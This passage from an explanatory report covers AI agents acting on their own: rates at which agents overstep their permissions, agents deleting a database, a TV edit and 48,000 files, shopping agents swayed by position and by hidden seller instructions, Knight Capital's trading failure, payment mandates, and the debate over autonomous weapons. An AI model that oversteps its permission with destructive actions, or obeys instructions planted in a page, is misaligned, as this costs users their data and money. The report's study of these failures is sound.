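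More reasoning made almost no difference to how often agents overstepped, with rates of 19.3 percent at low effort and 19.1 percent at high effort. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9 percent of runs when doing so would cause direct harm and 20.8 percent when it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Higher stakes therefore did little to make these agents more careful. Ordinary pressures in the task led to more overstepping (23.5 percent) than planted malicious instructions did (17.6 percent), so defences against attackers wouldn't prevent much of the overstepping.

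Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for the rest. Asking may have prevented some overstepping, since the simulated user refused any forbidden proposal. But the agents decided for themselves when to ask, and those that asked may have been more careful anyway.

### Irreversible actions, shared parts and speed

Railway's 48-hour delay makes a wrong deletion less harmful, so an agent needs less certainty before it acts without asking. Other losses are permanent. A grid operator who cuts off a factory can restore its power but not the production it lost. Backups can also fail. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that wiped a finished season from a production server, so the show could not air.

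A backup protects data only if the same event is unlikely to destroy both copies. Suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of being lost in a year. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.01 percent, but if both copies are on one volume, it is close to 1 percent. PocketOS would have failed an N−1 test, because losing one volume meant losing both the database and its backups. Even a grid that passes the test can fail if its substations share software, because the test covers the loss of one line, and a faulty controller update could switch off lines at many substations at once.

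The faster an agent acts, the more damage it can do before someone stops it. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. If the rate was steady, someone who stopped the agent after ten seconds would still have lost nearly 5,000 files. A limit of ten deletions a minute, similar to Lazic and colleagues' limit on fans and valves, would have kept the loss to about 17 files over the full 100 seconds. It would also make a legitimate clean-up of 48,000 files take 80 hours, so an engineer might apply the limit only to irreversible deletions.

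## What happens when the system spends or trades money?

A shopping agent can do what it was asked, unlike the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, and still lose its user money by buying a worse or more expensive product than the one next to it. Researchers study such purchases in simulated shops, where they can change one detail of a page and see whether the agent buys something else.

### Choosing from a page of products

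*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, a study by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues first released in August 2025, used a mock shop that shows an agent eight products in two rows. Between trials, the researchers shuffled the products, randomly changed their prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and added tags such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick". Because the changes were random, a product that sold better in the top row did so because of its position, not because good products tend to be placed there.

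The analysis treats the agent as if it followed a softmax rule, with each feature of a product adding to or subtracting from its score. If a feature adds β to the score of a product that the agent buys with probability p, the new probability is:

p × exp(β) / (1 − p + p × exp(β))

For Claude Sonnet 4, the "Overall Pick" tag added 1.06 to the log-odds of purchase, which raises a 10 percent chance to 24 percent. The "Sponsored" tag lowered the same 10 percent chance to 9 percent. A place in the top row offset more than a doubling of the price for this model, but only a 17 percent increase for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

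During the study, Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the finished one. The preview version had slightly favoured the bottom row, and the finished version clearly favoured the top. Moving a product with a 10 percent chance of being chosen from the bottom row to the top would have cut that chance to 9.4 percent before the update and raised it to 16.6 percent afterwards. The brand of toilet paper the model chose most often also changed, although the products on offer were the same.

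Users can't easily remove this effect of position by instructing the agent. Telling the models to ignore position made no significant difference to Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 and only weakened the effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Also telling them to prioritize price made all three far more sensitive to price, but position still had some effect.

### What a place or a sales claim is worth

In an October 2026 audit, *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo measured such influences in money. They showed models two products with matching prices, ratings and specifications, and asked which one to recommend. They then added a sales claim to one product and raised its price in steps of a few percent. The claim's "price-equivalent" is the smallest increase at which the model picks that product no more than half the time.

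When the products were identical and cost the same, every model almost always picked the first one listed, breaking the tie like an on-call agent that takes the first candidate in its list. GPT-4o picked the first product in 56.3 percent of 14,976 trials overall, but most of those trials gave it another reason to choose, such as a claim or a difference in price. For the models most sensitive to price, making the first product about 3 percent more expensive was enough to reverse the choice.

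That is far from the doubling of price that Besbes and colleagues found for Claude Sonnet 4. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the gap. If two products are otherwise identical, the cheaper one is better, but a page of eight real products has no such obvious answer, so position can matter more. A small effect in a clean test is therefore poor evidence that position matters little in a real shop.

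The audit also shows why counting choices can mislead. These are some of the results for GPT-4o with headphones:

| Claim added to the product | Chosen at equal price | Price-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| "Only a few left in stock" | 95% | 1.6% |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers" | 100% | 12.9% |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" | 72% | 22.3% |

In the last row, the other product carried the claim "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", which states the same fact. GPT-4o chose the better-sounding version less often than it chose the scarce product, but it kept choosing that version at a much higher price. On $130 headphones, the wording could cost a buyer up to $29, compared with about $2 for the scarcity claim. The percentages are rough, since rewording the task moved the strongest ones by up to eight points. GPT-4o is also an old model.

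### The first offer wins

An agent can also buy by asking several sellers for offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market in which customers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive proposals and pay for one.

Every model in the study strongly favoured the first proposal it received, accepting it 60 to 100 percent of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 100 percent in some conditions. The study reports that answering first gave a 10 to 30 times advantage, but that overstates the mildest case, in which GPT-4.1 accepted the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent, a ratio of 4.5.

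Bansal and colleagues suggest that the agents were satisficing, or taking the first offer that was good enough. The buyer loses nothing by doing this if all the offers are equally good, but sellers in this market can affect the order of the offers by answering faster.

Suppose two restaurants sell the same meal, which costs each $7 to make. One answers at once and charges $12. The other takes a few seconds longer and charges $10. If 90 of 100 agents accept the first offer, the slower restaurant sells 10 meals and earns $30. If it cut its price to $8, its earnings would fall to about $10, because most agents pay before they see its offer and the lower price would bring in few new customers. If it answered first and kept its price at $10, it would sell 90 meals and earn $270. Both restaurants therefore have more reason to spend money on faster software than on better or cheaper food. Until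 the slower one catches up, 90 customers pay $2 more than they need to.

When the researchers increased the number of sellers in the search results from 3 to 100, customers' total benefit (the value of what they received minus what they paid) fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. One likely reason is that agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early offer from one of them.

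A marketplace could remove most of the reward for speed by holding all proposals until a deadline and delivering them together in random order. Agents might still favour the first proposal on the list, but sellers couldn't get that place by answering faster.

### Agents compared with people

People are also swayed by position and advertising, so an agent could have all these biases and still shop as well as its user. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, compared agents with people. They ran 17 models through more than 80,000 trials in which an agent looked at two product pages and put one product in its basket. Thirty people each made 50 choices between the same pairs of products.

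The table shows how much the chance of a purchase changed, in percentage points, when a product had each feature. A "nudge" was an added line such as "This product is a best seller!"

| | Seen first | Higher rating | Lower price | Nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +4 | +5 | +9 | +10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9 | +47 | +33 | +37 |
| GPT-5 | +17 | +62 | +25 | +13 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | +89 | +3 | −1 | +1 |

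Cherep and colleagues describe the agents as strongly biased choosers, which seems too harsh for ratings and prices. Nobody had told the agents what the user wanted, and someone buying for a stranger could reasonably choose the cheaper or better-rated product every time. The human figures are also uncertain, and only the effect of the nudges was statistically significant.

The effects of order are harder to defend. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, almost always bought the product it was shown first. When ratings and prices matched, most of the 17 models instead favoured the product whose page they were shown second. GPT-4o was 39.5 percentage points less likely to buy a product if it was shown first, but it favoured the first product in Buecheler and colleagues' audit, where both products appeared in one message. GPT-4o therefore has no fixed preference for a position that a user could learn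 and correct for.

Stating a user's preference had a large effect on agents' choices. When agents were told that the user didn't trust expert recommendations, the nudge that cited experts lost nearly all its influence. But agents tended to neglect everything else once a preference was stated. An agent told only that the user is on a tight budget may give up a great deal of quality to save very little money.

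### What has changed in newer models

Position seems to matter less when agents reason more. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, compared five models with records of human shoppers over 7,000 sessions. The agents inspected more listings than people did and were less deterred by a low rank. Position affected their final choices mainly at lower reasoning effort. But the agents were least likely to inspect listings in the middle of the page, so they could miss good products there. Besbes and colleagues' later tests, on models including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, also found position effects that differed between models, so sellers and users can't assume these effects have disappeared.

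Crude manipulation has become less effective. In Bansal and colleagues' market, some businesses claimed invented awards or hid instructions to the agent in their descriptions. Hidden instructions often diverted all of GPT-4o's payments but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Yet Sonnet 4.5 was one of two models that in some cases accepted the first offer every time, so a model that resists one kind of influence may still be open to another.

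More ordinary persuasion still works. Alhamoud, in *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly*, reports that the framing used in product-comparison articles shifted the rankings of all seven models tested, including GPT-5.4. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, found that reasoning can make some persuasion more effective. They had six models, among them GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, buy groceries in a simulated shop. With high reasoning effort, the share of choices that kept a product preselected by the shop fell from 92 to 86 percent, while the share that followed a label about customer satisfaction rose from 96 to 98 percent. An agent that thinks longer gives more weight to information on the page, much of which the seller writes.

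Some new models, called "decision models", do no written reasoning. They output a probability for each available option, and the software takes the most probable one. *Nudging Decision Models* (Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues, 2026) reports that a whole shopping trip took about six seconds and cost about a tenth of a cent. The three models tested kept the preselected product in 97.5 to 99.9 percent of choices. The shop preselected each product in half of the runs, so the default almost always overrode any preference the models had between the products.

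It is less clear whether models still prefer the first offer. The evidence comes from models available in October 2025, and newer ones may be better at waiting. Someone using an agent to collect quotes could check by having it report how many it received before it paid.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Trading firms gave software control over large sums long before language models existed. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of an error in a program that sent orders to stock exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in its 2013 order against the firm.

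The program received customers' orders, called parent orders, and split each into smaller child orders for the exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted completed shares, and never tested whether Power Peg still worked afterward.

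In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the program's eight servers. The new code reused a flag, a marker attached to an order, that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the servers, and Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check. When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled flagged orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it received no signal that the parent orders were complete.

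Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but the emails weren't designed as alerts, and staff didn't act on them. Staff later tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused flagged orders to start Power Peg on those servers too.

In about 45 minutes, the program turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with roughly $3.5 billion of stock it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of stock it hadn't meant to sell. It eventually lost about $10 million for each minute the program ran.

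The fault lay in Power Peg, the code that Knight had left on the eighth server, and in the lack of any control that could stop it. Power Peg didn't weigh options, so a better trading strategy would have made no difference. Staff made one poor choice of repair, but the losses had already begun. The SEC pointed out that Knight had no check comparing the orders leaving the program with the orders entering it. Even a crude check would have shown that 212 incoming orders were producing millions of outgoing ones.

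### Limits that apply before a trade

A rule requiring such controls was already in force. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in 2010. It applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange, and it requires controls that act before an order gets there. These must be reasonably designed to:

- block orders that would take a customer or the broker over a preset limit on credit or capital;
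- reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, and orders that look like duplicates;
- block trades that the customer or broker isn't allowed to make;
- keep unauthorised people from using the trading system.

The broker must control these checks itself, review them every year and have its chief executive certify them. Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule, and it paid $12 million.

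The limit on total exposure mattered most in this case. Knight's trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on order size would have let nearly all of them through. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades collected, but it hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. At the average rate the unwanted positions grew, the account would have reached $2 million in less than a second.

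Like the braking filter on a driverless car, these controls work regardless of why an order was chosen, so they don't distinguish sensible trades from foolish ones. An agent with a $2 million limit could lose much of that money on trades that pass every check, so whoever sets the limit has to decide how much they can afford to lose.

### Permission to pay

A shopper who lets an agent use a credit card needs similar limits and a record of what the agent was allowed to buy. Bansal and colleagues mention the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google developed with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal. It records permission in "mandates" with a cryptographic signature, which shows whether anyone has altered the record since the user signed it.

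When Google launched the protocol in September 2025, it said that a user who is present signs a mandate for a particular basket, with its items and price. A user who won't be present signs a mandate in advance that sets conditions, such as size 9 running shoes for at most $100, bought by Friday. The agent can then buy any pair that meets them. A rival protocol from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, launched the same month, gives the seller a payment token that works only for that seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time. An agent that misuses this token can do little damage, unlike with the token that PocketOS's agent found.

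These records can prove that an agent exceeded its permission, but not that it chose well. If the agent buys uncomfortable shoes for $99 because they were listed first, the purchase still satisfies the mandate. The user could write narrower conditions, but writing enough of them would more or less mean choosing the shoes themselves.

In the United States, the user would probably bear that loss. Federal rules cap a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card at $50, but the cap doesn't cover use by someone with the cardholder's actual, implied or apparent authority. The protections for debit cards and bank transfers similarly exclude payments by someone the customer gave the means of access, until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. An agent that makes a poor choice within its instructions looks much like a friend who borrows a card and buys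 the wrong thing. The user can still return the shoes if the shop allows it, or dispute the charge if they never arrive.

If the agent spends $300 under a $100 mandate, the user has a much better case, and the signed record is good evidence. The bank might still argue that the user gave the agent apparent authority by handing it the card. Lawmakers wrote these rules with human helpers in mind, so it isn't clear how they apply to software. The company that supplies the agent may also limit its liability by contract.

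Financial regulators have started to address AI agents, so far mostly through guidance and reviews. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, discussed them in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025. It warned that agents might act without human approval, exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and make decisions that are hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider where to require a person's approval and how to track and restrict what agents do. In January 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened a review of how AI could change retail finance, including more autonomous systems that act for customers.

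FINRA's suggestions differ in how much they depend on human attention. Requiring approval for every trade would have the same problem as with coding agents, whose users approve almost everything. A limit on total exposure works without anyone watching. If Knight's limit had been connected, it would have stopped the orders without anyone needing to read an email.

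## What does it mean for a weapon to select its target?

Knight's exposure limit could have protected the firm without anyone approving each trade. Armed forces can similarly limit a weapon by restricting where, when and against what it may fire. Governments disagree about whether such limits are enough when no person has chosen the particular target. Most definitions of an autonomous weapon depend on whether a person makes that choice, so the answer affects which weapons a treaty might restrict and who is to blame for a wrongful strike.

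### Two official definitions

Under the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, a weapon is autonomous if it "can select and engage targets" after activation without further operator input, as Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*. If an operator has already selected the individual targets or a specific group of them, the weapon is only semi-autonomous.

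The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which works to protect victims of war, uses a similar definition. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after activation. The weapon fires when its sensors detect something that fits a "target profile", such as the shape or radar signature of a type of military vehicle, so the user can't know in advance exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

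The ICRC's definition includes land mines, which need no AI, but the directive exempts them. Both definitions cover weapons that a supervisor can stop, so a veto alone doesn't make a weapon semi-autonomous.

The American wording may be out of date. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive. It isn't clear whether the department has done so.

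Government experts meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons spent years on their own definition. Their draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025), refers to weapons that can "identify, select, and engage" a target. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes the word "identify" as one of the most debated issues at a 2025 session. Including it could narrow the definition, because a state might have a person do a token part of the identifying and then claim that the weapon isn't autonomous.

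### From 400 vehicles to one target

Armed forces find, identify, prioritise, select and engage targets in stages. In the NATO procedure Sari describes, staff locate possible targets and put them on a candidate list. They check the intelligence, remove anything they may not lawfully attack, and rank the rest. Just before an attack, the crew must confirm that the object they are aiming at is the approved target.

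Suppose an army is looking for rocket launchers and uses software for the early stages:

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Finding | Software detects 400 vehicles in drone footage |
| Identifying | It labels 29 of them as rocket launchers |
| Prioritising | It ranks the 29 by the threat they seem to pose |
| Selecting | An officer approves the first vehicle on the list |
| Engaging | An aircraft's crew confirms the vehicle and fires |

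Suppose also that ten of the vehicles really are launchers. The software recognises nine of them, and mislabels 5 percent of the other 390, or about 20. Only 9 of the 29 vehicles on the list are launchers. Unless the ranking tends to put real launchers first, an officer who approves the first vehicle without checking will be right 31 percent of the time.

This is not an autonomous weapon under either definition, because the officer selects the target. But the software removed 371 vehicles, including one real launcher, before the officer saw any, and it ranked the rest. If selection includes filtering and ranking, as it did for the on-call agent, most of the selection was automatic.

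CSIS argues that software which fuses sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. Sari distinguishes such software from weapon systems because it causes no physical effects and at least one person makes a decision before anyone fires. This distinction is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for how much the person decides, and Sari accepts that some systems may reduce the operator's role to confirming a result.

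Nobody approves the particular target that an autonomous weapon attacks. In another article, *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026), Sari gives the example of Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area and searches for radar signals. If a signal matches its library of hostile air-defence systems, Harpy dives on the source. People have decided that such radars are lawful targets, compiled the library and set how close a match must be. Harpy determines which radar to destroy, and it can attack one that nobody knew was there.

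In law, selecting a target means settling which particular person or object the weapon will hit, whether or not the weapon weighs alternatives. Harpy can attack the first radar that meets its criteria, as a satisficer would, without comparing it with others. A land mine does even less, since it only explodes when triggered.

The chair of the Geneva talks made the same distinction in September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. If the people planning an attack have chosen a particular enemy formation, they have determined the target. If they name only a class of targets and the system determines which members to attack, the weapon counts as autonomous.

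### Targeting software in recent wars

The best-documented systems make suggestions to people. Project Maven, an American programme, detects and tracks objects in drone video and satellite images. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in February 2024 that it had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 American air strikes in Iraq and Syria on a single day that month. In army tests that Manson described, soldiers correctly identified tanks 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. Newer versions may do much better.

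Israel has used a system called Habsora in Gaza. According to reports that Sari cites, it cross-references phone, image and location data, for instance to check that a suspect's phone is at a particular address, before it alerts an analyst. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine now produced 100 a day, half of which the army attacked.

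The most disputed figures concern Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly rated people on how likely they were to be militants. Yuval Abraham's "Lavender" (2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, cites six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said the system had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspects early in the war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mostly to check that the person was male.

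Abraham's sources also said that the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, a figure that reportedly came from a manual check of several hundred names. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. The rate covered only people wrongly marked as militants, not bystanders killed in the strikes.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. It gave no review times or error rates of its own, so outsiders can't settle the dispute. In both accounts, people approved the targets, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon under either definition.

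### Can a machine do the legal checking?

The law of war limits attacks in three main ways. Distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians.

The ICRC argues that these judgments depend on context and that people must make them. Since the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know what it will hit, they must make sure in advance that every strike it could carry out would be lawful. This may be feasible for a gun that shoots at missiles over the open sea, but it is much harder for a weapon that targets vehicles. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a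 time and then goes back to carrying only civilians. People can change status even faster, because a soldier who surrenders is protected at once.

Sari replies that the duty to verify applies to a specific person or object, and no such target exists when the user activates the weapon. The weapon must therefore do some of the checking itself after activation. If the law required people to do all the checking, every autonomous weapon would be unlawful, and even the ICRC doesn't believe that.

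This is a strong objection to the ICRC's claim that nobody can delegate legal judgments to a machine, but a weaker one to the limits the ICRC proposes. If everything in an area that fits the profile is a missile, approving the category in advance is almost as good as approving each target. Sari also accepts that current systems can't make proportionality judgments, and suggests that a weapon could break off an attack whenever it would need to make one. The weapon would still have to recognise that civilians or their property were at risk.

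### Who answers for a wrong strike

The experts' December 2025 draft states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". Critics of autonomous weapons worry that responsibility might not fall on any person either. Suppose a commander sends a weapon to destroy military radars and it hits a civilian airport's radar instead. The commander didn't choose the airport, and a war crime usually requires intent or knowledge.

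Supporters can answer that commanders are already responsible for subordinates whose individual shots they don't choose, and that a state must make reparation for unlawful attacks by its forces even if it can't convict anyone. This is convincing if the commander was careless about where to send the weapon, but less so if everyone followed the rules and the weapon failed in a way that its tests hadn't revealed. Human approval doesn't fully solve the problem, since an officer who had 20 seconds to decide could reasonably blame the list.

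### Speed and incoming missiles

A missile that flies at 700 metres per second and first appears 14 kilometres away arrives in 20 seconds. If several come at once, a person can't assess each one in that time. Ships have therefore carried the Phalanx gun since 1980. According to Sari, the gun searches for threats, evaluates and tracks them, and fires without input from an operator during the engagement.

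Few people object to this use, but it is a weaker precedent for attacking people on a list of suspects, who seldom have to be attacked within 20 seconds. The ICRC points out that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and with someone able to intervene.

Jamming is a better argument for autonomy in attack, because no one can approve a target once the drone has lost its radio link. But with some Ukrainian drones, a pilot can mark a target before the link fails, and the drone steers itself the rest of the way. The ICRC doesn't count a drone as autonomous merely because it can lock on to a target that a person has chosen.

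In March 2003 the computer system of an American Patriot missile-defence battery misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The crew had about a minute to decide and did not correct the error. They fired, killing both airmen.

### Would machines make fewer mistakes?

People shoot the wrong targets too. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a soldier's case for human judgment, acknowledges this in its title. A machine doesn't panic or seek revenge, and it can wait for better information because it has no life to lose. In September 2026, Russia made the broader claim that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm.

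This could be true for some weapons and targets, but a low error rate in tests may not hold in battle. Maven's results in snow show how much conditions can matter, and an enemy will try to create conditions in which the software fails. Every copy of a program also has the same flaws, so one mistaken profile could cause the same wrong strike in many places.

A lower error rate per strike can still produce more errors in total if the number of strikes rises. If people choose 50 targets a year and get 10 percent wrong, they make five errors a year. If software lets an army attack 50 targets a day and only 1 percent are wrong, the army makes five errors every ten days. A fair comparison needs both the error rate and the number of strikes.

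### What states agreed in Geneva

On 4 September 2026, the Geneva experts adopted by consensus a report with a definition, limits drawn from existing law, and a requirement for human judgment and control. The ICRC had urged them to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and to allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute.

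The states then had to decide what to do with the report. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting that month, records these positions:

| State | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Russia | No new prohibitions; each state decides how people control its weapons |
| United States | Several more years of expert work on how existing law applies |
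| China | Further development of rules, under a mandate that everyone accepts |
| India | Continued discussion, without stigmatising the technology |
| United Kingdom | A new mandate with broad support; no call for a treaty |
| France | Open to negotiating an instrument, or to another mandate that wins consensus |
| Austria | Negotiations on a new protocol |

The main conference ended on 21 November. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At about 2 a.m. on the last morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both. By 3:30 a.m., the draft used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

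The states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They left open whether it will be legally binding or prohibit anything, and any one of them can block the result. Løvold, who favours a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States, as does JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The talks will continue until 2028, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026).

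### The Pentagon's plans

Meanwhile, the United States is changing its own rules, Directive 3000.09. A week after the president ordered the update, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid revision and asked what would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force.

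Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic, one of its suppliers, in February and March 2026. The company had refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States.

The department plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that calls for the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The command needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if no law is ready.

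Despite the command's name, its stated mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems. Under the directive's definition, a drone is not autonomous if a pilot chooses its targets. The updated directive will partly determine how many of the command's drones select their own targets. The command is due to start work before the Geneva talks end.
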